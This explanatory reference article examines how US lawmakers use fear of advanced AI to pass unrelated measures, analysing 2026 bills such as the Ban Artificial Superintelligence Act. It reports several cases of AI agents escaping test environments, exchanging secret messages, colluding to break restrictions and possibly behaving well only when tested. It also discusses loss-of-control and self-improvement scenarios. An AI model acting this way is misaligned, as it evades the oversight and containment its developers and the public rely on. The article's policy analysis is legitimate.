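# When lawmakers use fear of advanced AI for other ends: how AI safety advocacy is redirected and what might prevent it

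## How warnings about AI reached lawmakers

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies and the public to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It began among a few researchers and nonprofit groups. Since 2023 it has reached legislatures, above all the US Congress and the statehouses of California and New York, and some of what advocates asked for has become law. Once lawmakers start listening to warnings about AI, they can also redirect them, using the support the warnings create to promote a bill they already wanted, a military programme or a rule that favours one company, while doing little or nothing about the danger itself.

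### What the advocates fear and what they ask for

The central worry is loss of control. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot yet tell from those numbers how the model will act in situations the training didn't cover. Unintended behaviour is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system more capable than its supervisors might conceal it, or acquire money and computing power that nobody meant it to have, and people might then be unable to correct it. Advocates count human extinction among the possible results. They often use the term "x-risk", short for existential risk, which also covers other permanent catastrophes.

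Many of them worry especially about recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) defined this as a hypothetical future AI's ability to improve its own capabilities automatically. Each version could then help build a stronger one, and overseers would have less time to find an error before the next system inherited it.

Until recently, the warnings rested mostly on theory and controlled tests. Then in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies that train the most capable models, disclosed within roughly a week of each other that models had escaped their test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies paused some evaluations while they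 added monitoring. The incidents show that developers can fail to contain a system during a test. They are much weaker evidence that a system would try to take power from people, so someone can accept the reports in full and still doubt that AI will cause human extinction.

Advocates want very different things from governments. The mildest request is that developers publish their plans for avoiding catastrophe and report serious incidents. Others want outsiders to check the developers' work. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes two such bills that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed in 2026. One directs a state agency to designate independent organisations that assess new frontier models, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. A stricter version would require government approval before a company releases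 a very capable model. Some advocates want a pause in development, or a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and Britain had taken up the idea of a ban by September 2026.

Advocates disagree about which of these to press for. In *AISN #85*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described one camp that wants to convince developers to stop advancing their models' capabilities, and another that wants the developers it considers most responsible to stay in the lead. A legislator who meets both camps will hear two quite different requests.

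### How a bill moves

A member of the House or Senate, known as the sponsor, introduces a bill. The chamber refers it to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get past committee. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. According to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, Cruz wanted a "light" regulatory touch and had just introduced a bill to let AI companies seek decade-long waivers from federal rules.

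In the Senate, a bill can pass by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but any senator can block this by objecting. Otherwise, its supporters usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before a simple majority can pass it. The House and the Senate must then agree on one text. The president may sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

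Few bills get through all this alone, so legislators try to attach them to must-pass bills, which Congress cannot easily let fail. These include the annual defence authorisation act and the twelve appropriations bills that fund the government each year. Members who would vote against a measure on its own may accept it to save the larger bill. Legislators can also use a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority.

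States write their own AI laws unless federal law overrides them, which lawyers call preemption. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's main AI safety law, told The New Republic in *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* that Congress typically gains this power by enacting a comprehensive scheme of its own. If Congress barred state laws without replacing them, he expected that the courts would have to settle the matter. Safety advocates could therefore gain nationwide protections from a strong federal law, but a weak one could override stronger state laws.

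### From open letters to statutes

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a licensing agency for powerful models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. More hearings followed, and in the autumn the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, invited executives and their critics to a series of closed forums, but none of this led to a federal safety law for frontier models.

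California moved faster. Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required outside audits of large models and a means of shutting them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against it. Eight of California's members of Congress also asked Newsom to veto it, complaining that it dwelt on hypothetical existential risks and neglected present harms such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and appointed a working group, whose report shaped a milder successor, SB 53, which he signed in 2025. SB 53 drops the audits and the shutdown requirement and relies on transparency instead. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of serious injury to more than 50 people or of $1 billion in damage. The dangers it covers include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", a risk that opponents of SB 1047 had dismissed as hypothetical.

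In 2025, meanwhile, Senator Ted Cruz put a moratorium on state AI regulation into the Republicans' budget reconciliation bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had resisted the moratorium, announced a compromise with him at the end of June. She abandoned the compromise less than 24 hours later, according to *Who really won the moratorium fight?* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

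The moratorium also threatened state laws on deepfakes, scams against the elderly and discrimination in lending, so the 99 senators who opposed it were not necessarily endorsing the warnings about loss of control. The vote did show that Congress would not readily override state law without replacing it. Republican leaders tried again through the defence authorisation act, but that attempt also failed, The New Republic reported. President Donald Trump turned to an executive order in December; a draft would have cut funding to states with laws like SB 53.

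New York acted in the same month. Its legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier developers, and Governor Kathy Hochul pushed for a rewrite modeled on California's law. Transformer described the change in a headline as gutting the bill. Illinois followed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called the Illinois act the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

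### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

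People inside the industry had given such warnings before. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon's message spread so much further. This may be partly because the break-outs from testing had happened a few weeks earlier, and partly because colleagues still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend). Samuel Marks, another team leader there, added that concern tended to rise with seniority.

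These are the personal judgements of well-placed people, and outsiders cannot check the numbers. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, called the warnings impossible to validate. It also reported a common suspicion among critics that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and invite rules that would protect them from competitors. Coxon replied that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company vested, which is a fair answer for himself but does not settle what the companies stand to gain.

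Congress reacted within days. Senators of both parties were already negotiating a safety bill, and Hawley sent Altman sixteen questions about an OpenAI test that had led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and invited colleagues to a closed briefing with Hinton and other researchers. Groups such as ControlAI, which briefs legislators on extinction risk, had already made the argument to them in private. LaCasse also reported that OpenAI had written to congressional offices on 9 September, urging Congress to pass "foundational AI safety legislation".

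### How widely people share the concern

Polling is a better guide to public opinion than an audience of 100 million, since not everyone in an audience agrees with the message. In one survey that Hiscott and Hendrycks cited after the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Larger shares named other issues, including government corruption, the cost of living and the war in Iran. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois, told Politico that AI is consistently one of the top issues, if not the top one, when he talks to voters at home.

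The 56% figure measures how important voters consider the issue, not how much they fear it, and it combines AI with data centres. A voter afraid of extinction and a voter angry about a data centre near their town could therefore give the same answer. The concern is real and common, but it is not about any single thing, which gives lawmakers considerable freedom to decide what voters are demanding.

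Many groups already know what they want from lawmakers on AI. Child-safety campaigners want age checks and legal liability for chatbots. Their cause gained force when the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Advocates for workers want help for people whose jobs AI replaces, and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed that leading AI companies pay into a fund for it. Civil rights organisations want developers to test for discrimination in the algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a home. Writers, musicians and publishers want control over, or payment for, the works on which companies train their models. Opponents of data centres object to the buildings and their demands on local power and water, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (*AISN*) *#78* reported that they held protests across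 the country in July 2026. National security hawks want the United States to stay ahead of China and to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Many AI companies want one set of federal rules in place of many state ones. Silicon Valley executives and investors put more than $100 million into a super PAC, a political committee with no limit on its spending, to support candidates friendly to the industry, according to *AISN #62*.

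### The election of November 2026

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans. According to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), the cost of living and perceived corruption defined the campaign. The Associated Press's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026) reported that the party would have at least 54 Senate seats and well over the 218 House seats needed for a majority.

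AI was a lesser theme. Voters passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict data centres, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside those measures and certain local races. Campaign groups that favour regulation still did well. Tomorrow Together won all six races in which it spent money, while the industry's main super PAC lost the only competitive race it entered. Six wins do not prove much about AI in a year when one party swept the country, but they may make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money. That is partly why Hashim expects a strong law on frontier AI in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models.

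For that forecast to come true, a bill has to get past the Senate's 60-vote rule and the president. With 54 seats, the Democrats would need six Republicans to end debate. Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto", though he added that he would probably make deals at some point. The Democrats do gain control of the committees, though, which lets them schedule markups and issue subpoenas. Foster and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also want a House select committee on AI, which members of the committees already responsible for the subject may resist. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Any AI bill that the old Congress has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it with text the new majority will support.

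## What counts as redirection

Redirection means using the political support created by a warning to obtain something that does little or nothing about the danger. For example, a legislator who hears that advanced AI could escape human control and uses the alarm to pass a law on library funding is redirecting that support, even if the libraries badly need the money. The term does not imply that anyone acted in bad faith.

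Whether a law counts as redirection depends on the warning its supporters used to win votes for it. For example, a law that pays to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI is a direct response if its supporters warned of unemployment, but redirection if they warned that AI could kill everyone. Politicians often give both warnings in one speech, so redirection is hard to prove even though it is easy to allege.

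### Four questions for judging a measure

The following questions are this reference's own device, not an established test from law or political science.

1. Did its backers want it before the warning?
2. Would it reduce the danger if it worked as written?
3. Did it need the warning to win support?
4. Did it take the place of a measure that would have addressed the danger?

Old bills, speeches and party platforms usually show whether a measure's backers wanted it before the warnings about AI. If they did, and for other reasons, it is a pet project, though it may still be a good idea. Because the warnings came in waves, a measure can predate one warning and still be a response to an earlier one. For example, a politician who proposed a measure in the spring of 2026, before that September's alarm, may have taken it from the open letter of March 2023.

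The question about reducing the danger matters most. Answering it requires working out how a clause would change what somebody does, and how that would make the harm less likely. For example, a law might require developers to test each new model for deception and hold back any that fail. If the tests work, fewer deceptive models go into use, and one is less likely to escape control. Library funding would have no comparable effect. People who doubt that AI could cause extinction can also answer the question by supposing, for the sake of argument, that the danger is real. The question says "if it worked as written" because a bill's text cannot settle whether officials would enforce the law well.

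A measure depended on the warning if it could not have passed without it. Signs of this include earlier failures of the same bill and new supporters who cite the warning as their reason. A measure that already has plenty of support uses up little of the support that advocates have built.

It is hardest to establish whether a measure took the place of a better one, because this requires judging what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence is a specific decision, such as negotiators cutting a testing requirement to make room for another clause, or a committee chair refusing to hear a safety bill because the chamber had already passed something about AI.

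A measure counts as redirection if it would do little about the danger people were warned about and would not have passed without that warning. If it also displaced a safety measure, the redirection left people less safe than they would have been. A proposal's age doesn't prove redirection by itself, but it is a good reason to check whether the proposal meets these conditions.

### Compromise, vote trading and weak laws

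Legislators seldom pass a bill as first written, and advocates may call any disappointing result a betrayal. Most of these results are better described in more ordinary terms.

In a compromise, opponents settle on a text that each can accept. The result is often dilution, which weakens a measure without changing its purpose. California's SB 53, the milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047, involved both. Advocates got much less than they had asked for, but the law still addresses catastrophic risk, including loss of control, so their support helped pass a law aimed at the danger they had described.

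A safety law can be diluted until almost nothing remains without being a case of redirection. A federal law that only required developers to publish a statement of good intentions would do little about the danger, but if nobody gained anything else from it, it would simply be a weak law. If it also overrode stronger state laws, as the companies had wanted all along, fear of AI would have helped them obtain preemption, and it would be fair to call that redirection. It might also be regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

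Vote trading, or logrolling, comes closer to redirection. A senator who wants a law on testing AI models might promise to support a colleague's irrigation project in return for a vote on the testing law. Some of the support for AI safety then helps the irrigation project, but it also gains a vote for the testing law, and if both measures pass, the advocates have what they wanted. The trade becomes redirection if the irrigation project passes and the testing law either fails or passes without its tests. It is similarly unclear what each side would actually receive from proposals to package preemption with online safety bills.

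People who take the danger seriously can also disagree about how to reduce it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, opposed a permanent, unilateral US ban on superintelligence. He thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. He also wanted a federal AI agency, as he had told the Senate in 2023. It would be odd to call this redirection, because he wants to use the alarm about AI for much the same purpose as the bill's sponsors.

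A proposal can be inadequate without being redirection. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, contrasted these voluntary guidelines with Sanders and Casar's much stronger framework. Companies could ignore the guidelines, and the careless ones probably would. But an organisation that followed them might keep better control of its agents, so the bill has a modest connection to the danger.

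Finally, some efforts fail without being redirected. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left the bill's supporters with nothing, but it did not divert their support to another project. A law can also pass and then prove useless, for instance because models learn to recognise the tests it requires and behave well only during them. That would be a reason to change the tests, but it would not show that the legislators had another aim.

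### Old motives and new clauses

The fact that a bill's sponsor has wanted something like it for years is weak evidence against the bill, though critics often bring it up. Suppose a legislator has long wanted a federal AI regulator because of biased lending algorithms, and now proposes one that could also stop the release of a model that deceives its testers. The regulator would have that power no matter what first interested the legislator in the subject.

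Rejecting measures because they are old would also mean rejecting most of what safety advocates propose. Many of them asked for a pause in 2023, three years before the escapes from test environments that they now cite in its favour. They would reasonably reply that the new evidence supports the old proposal. A politician can give the same reply, and in both cases it is valid only if the evidence does support the proposal.

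Motives are more useful for predicting how a bill will change in negotiation. A sponsor who has to give something up will usually protect the clauses they cared about most from the start. If a senator wrote a bill mainly to help construction unions, and included model testing to attract safety advocates, the senator will probably cut the testing first. So advocates have good reason to learn a sponsor's history, even when they like the current text.

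A similar distinction applies to additions to a safety bill. Suppose a bill on model testing picks up a section on community colleges. If the bill passes with the testing intact, the addition does no harm, because the bill reduces the danger as much as it would have without it. The addition even helps if it wins over a few reluctant members. But it could also drive away votes that the bill needs to reach 60 in the Senate. Or negotiators might drop the testing and keep the popular college section, so that the addition replaces the safety measure. Members could then tell voters they had passed an AI law, and they would feel less pressure to pass another. Since this can happen at any stage, the text that finally passes matters more than the sponsors' original draft.

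### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon's resignation, and released its text on 23 September. The bill is a hard case because it combines a measure taken directly from the warnings with others that its sponsors might have wanted anyway. Sanders has campaigned for decades against the power of the very rich, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office described the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Sanders had criticized oligarchs in his speeches for years before he took up the concern about uncontrollable machines.

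Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that progressives saw the ban as a top priority for Congress and for possible Democratic presidential candidates. Politicians generally hope to gain votes from the laws they propose, and advocates depend on that hope, so the bill's provisions are better evidence of what its sponsors would do with alarm about AI.

The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. "Exceeds human cognitive ability" is vague, since a pocket calculator already exceeds it in arithmetic. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll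 Call, 2026) describes a narrower test, which requires the system to exceed human cognition across domains.

This clause responds directly to the warning, because if nobody builds a system capable of overpowering humanity, no such system can escape control. Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders had already called for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported building it. Sanders took up their proposal and went further by making the ban permanent. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

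A developer might discover that it had built a superintelligence only after finishing it, when a ban might be too late. The bill therefore also prohibits systems that show signs of approaching superintelligence. In the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, Del Schlangen quoted the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and any one of them makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside a company.

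One of the traits, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, corresponds to the fear of recursive self-improvement. Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Reason and Roll Call. All of these could help a system escape its supervisors or hide what it was doing. The list also includes helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A system that did this might obey its users perfectly and still contribute to a catastrophe. This is a different route to mass death, but safety advocates have warned about it too, and it has nothing to do with wages or corporate power.

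Schlangen argued in Reason that the bill would criminalise AI that companies already use, drawing on the sponsors' September announcement. The announcement described current models as able to hack into computers by getting around restrictions and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list, so if the sponsors described the models correctly, the bill would outlaw those models.

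Schlangen also cited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers systems that automate research, even if the effect is not great. Its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and recklessness in law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An engineer who never intended to build a superintelligence might therefore face prosecution for continuing to work on a model after noticing that it could do AI research.

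The sponsors could answer that automating "the process" of AI research means doing all of it, from the first idea to the finished model, and that current systems do only parts of it. A court might accept this reading, but it fits badly with the sponsors' press release, and a criminal law should not leave people to guess which reading will prevail. The sponsors could also point to the proposed department's duty to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model after altering it. But it is uncertain whether anyone can remove a model's research ability and leave it useful for other work. Based on the quoted text, Schlangen has the better argument.

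But this argument is about how much the bill forbids. A law can forbid far too much AI, and deserve criticism for it, while its purpose is still to prevent catastrophe. A libertarian magazine might be expected to oppose a new federal department, but its long-standing views do not make its reading of the bill wrong, just as Sanders's do not make the bill wrong.

A broad law could lead to redirection later, however. If every leading company is already breaking it, officials have to choose which to prosecute. They might choose based on the danger each company poses, or on which one has annoyed the president.

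**The pause** would stop development of advanced AI until the new department existed and had issued safety rules. Casar told reporters that it would not apply to all AI systems and spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. Axios called the pause a "renewed demand", as Sanders had already asked for one in a March 2026 bill on data centres. He took the idea from AI safety advocates, and the March bill quotes their 2023 letter at length.

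The sponsors presented the pause as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta had said that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. These promises were conditional, so the argument holds only if the condition has been met. To show that it had, Sanders's office pointed to the summer's incidents. In July, the office reported, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

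Such incidents are good evidence that the company's safeguards had failed, but not that its systems could overthrow a government, and a person might reasonably want better monitoring rather than a general halt. If the danger is as the advocates describe, though, a pause would help by giving regulators time to write rules before developers built stronger systems. How much it helped would depend partly on other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements and to use export controls to keep others from building superintelligence.

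The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. Companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one to the public. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their existence. It would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that violated the bans would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the forced dissolution of a business. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

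Suspicion of a pet project is most reasonable over the new Cabinet department. Reason remarked drily that saving humanity "naturally" required one. Progressives tend to favour strong regulators, and Congress could have given the work to an existing department, as Hawley and Blumenthal proposed to do with the Department of Energy. But people with different politics had also wanted a new agency. In 2023 Altman asked for one to license powerful models, and Marcus supported the idea while opposing this bill. Somebody would have to inspect the models and enforce the ban, and the duties the sponsors listed concern dangerous AI.

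One weakness of using a cabinet department is that the president can fire its head. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The pause would last only until the department issued its rules, so a president who thought this way could try to end it early by having the department write lenient ones. The sponsors may have trusted a future administration too much, but that would be a mistake in designing the remedy, not redirection.

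**Support and displacement.** Without a fear of losing control, hardly anyone would want to ban superintelligence, which does not yet exist and might cure diseases. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in a statement that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). The bill's supporters included people well placed to judge the danger. Cappelletti quoted Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the industry's present course. The bill would give Scholz and others like him the ban they wanted.

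There is little sign that the bill displaced a better measure. It was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and members of both parties kept working on other safety bills. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". His objection would become important if progressives refused to vote for anything short of a ban. But in an interview released on 11 November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republicans. He chose to address one of the dangers that most worries safety advocates and to postpone the new department. This was only an interview, and Casar cannot speak for Sanders, but a politician who had used the danger to get a department would be expected to do the opposite.

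The bill is not a case of redirection, because its main provisions would all reduce the danger its sponsors described. It may well be too broad, and a permanent ban may be unwise.

### Sanders's shorter week and data centre moratorium

Sanders has other proposals that fit the description of a pet project much better. In March 2024 he introduced a bill to cut the standard working week from 40 hours to 32 over four years, with no loss of pay. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, had introduced a House bill for a 32-hour week in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Sanders argued that workers had become far more productive since the 1940s and deserved a share of the gains, including those from AI. AI was one reason among several for an idea with a long history in the labour movement.

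By October 2025, AI had become a much larger reason for a shorter working week. The Democratic staff of the Senate's labour committee, on which Sanders was the senior minority member, published a report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. It recommended a 32-hour week among other measures. The estimate deserves little confidence because the staff used ChatGPT to produce it. Still, the remedy bears some relation to the problem, since shorter hours could spread the remaining work among more people if machines reduce the amount available.

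The staff report used a warning about jobs to support a shorter work week, which is a policy on jobs. If Sanders had tried to pass the shorter week by warning of extinction, it would have been an obvious case of redirection, because it would do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping control. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have been a convenient place to do that, but the list of provisions his office published for the bill contains nothing about working hours.

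The data centre bill is less clear-cut. Sanders introduced it in March 2026 and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. His office described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) opens with ten statements and actions by prominent people. Six are about replacing workers. The others include Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out" and Mark Zuckerberg's plan for a data centre the size of Manhattan. A second group of findings lists calls for regulation or a pause, including the 2023 letter and the demand to prohibit superintelligence.

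The bill would then halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. One is that the government review AI products before release, partly to ensure that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth of AI companies with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. Affected communities would need the power to reject them, and the centres would have to create union jobs at prevailing wages.

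The moratorium cannot end until all of these conditions are met, so even if Congress created a perfect system for preventing an AI catastrophe, construction would still have to wait for the rules on union labour. Many people consider such aims worthy, but Sanders held most of them long before he took an interest in superintelligence, and they would not make a dangerous model any safer.

The reporting requirements have even less to do with the danger. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish at least eleven kinds of information about each data centre, including its water use, noise, emissions, wages and number of jobs. None of it covers which models a company trains there or what those models can do, which a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know first.

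Even so, the moratorium would probably slow the development of more powerful AI. Developers need large amounts of computing power to train and run their models, and they would be limited to the data centres they already had. They could still improve their methods on existing chips, or build data centres abroad. The bill tries to prevent building abroad by prohibiting exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. But "comparable" refers to the whole set of conditions, so a government with strict safety rules and no plan to share the companies' wealth might not qualify. The export ban would therefore make it harder to train AI abroad, but it would also give other governments less reason to adopt safety rules without the other conditions.

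Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors wanted to buy time for strong federal rules. That is a plausible but indirect way to reduce the danger. The bill also probably did not need the fear of extinction to attract support, because many people already opposed data centres for local reasons, as the ballot measures of November 2026 showed. Safety advocates may have gained more support from the opponents of data centres than they gave in return.

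The moratorium also did not displace a safety bill. Six months later, Sanders again demanded a pause, but its end depended on a regulator and safety rules, not on union jobs or electricity bills. The moratorium went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. As written, it mixes safety measures with older aims, and it would do something about the danger. It would count as redirection if a later Congress, citing the same warnings from Hinton and the others, kept the protections for workers and electricity customers but removed both the construction halt and the review of AI products.

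## How existing aims are attached to a new fear

Sanders's data centre bill put union jobs and electricity prices next to a warning about human extinction. Legislators of both parties combine existing aims with fears about AI in this way, often for practical rather than cynical reasons.

### Why legislators start with a bill they already have

Public alarm can rise in a day, but a serious bill takes months to write. Staff draft it with the chamber's lawyers and gather comments from agencies and companies, while the sponsor looks for cosponsors, preferably from the other party. An office that starts the morning after a frightening news story will probably finish after the public has lost interest.

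The sponsor of an old bill already knows who supports it, who will fight it and roughly how many votes it has. So when reporters ask what a legislator is doing about AI, the quickest honest answer is often to name a bill from last year. The sponsor then has to explain how the bill addresses the new fear, which may take an extra section or only a new press release. Colleagues whose votes the sponsor needs will ask for something in return, which may be support for old bills of their own.

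All this was visible within about a week of Coxon's resignation. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Ted Lieu was urging support for a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a different bill that would let the companies control the kill switch. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, wrote that Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent because he thought it was the only idea that could succeed in the near term.

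These bills all relate to loss of control. Attaching existing aims to a new fear does more harm when the bill closest to passing is about something else. At the end of September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the election, a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs. Voters were already angry about those costs, so Coxon probably had little influence on the measure. But passing it would not have addressed the danger that had put AI on the front pages.

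### Solutions that wait for problems

Political scientists have studied this pattern for half a century. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, considers organisations such as universities, whose members disagree about goals, only partly understand how the place works, and drift in and out of decisions. It argues that problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a choice flow through such an organisation more or less independently. Each occasion is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have with them, and the decision depends on what is in the can at the time. So a solution may exist long before the problem it is attached to, and the paper describes "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer".

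They also built a computer simulation with ten choices, twenty problems and ten decision makers. Each problem attached to a choice adds to the energy needed to make it. Decision makers supply that energy, and each one goes to whichever available choice seems closest to completion. They make a choice once they have spent enough energy on it. Sometimes this resolves the attached problems. In other cases, called oversight, they decide before any problem has become attached. In flight, the problems move to another choice, which makes the original decision easy but leaves the problems unsolved. Oversight and flight were usually more common than resolution. A legislature would be doing something similar to flight if it handed every hard question about AI testing to a future commission and then easily passed the rest of the bill.

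Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts pointed out in *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001) that the model's simulation does not match the theory's verbal description. The simulation has no independent stream of solutions, only a number for how effectively people use their energy. It therefore cannot support the claim that solutions go looking for problems, which has to rest on observation of real politics.

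For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews in the late 1970s with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. He described policymaking as three streams. In the problem stream, a disaster or a new statistic persuades people that the government should act on a condition they had previously put up with. In the policy stream, specialists spend years drafting proposals and criticising each other's. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

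The streams mostly run separately, and a law becomes much more likely when someone joins them. Kingdon called that person a policy entrepreneur. Policy entrepreneurs could be legislators, officials, lobbyists or academics, and they have usually waited a long time with a favourite proposal. They get their chance during a policy window, a short period when a problem has enough attention for a law on it to pass.

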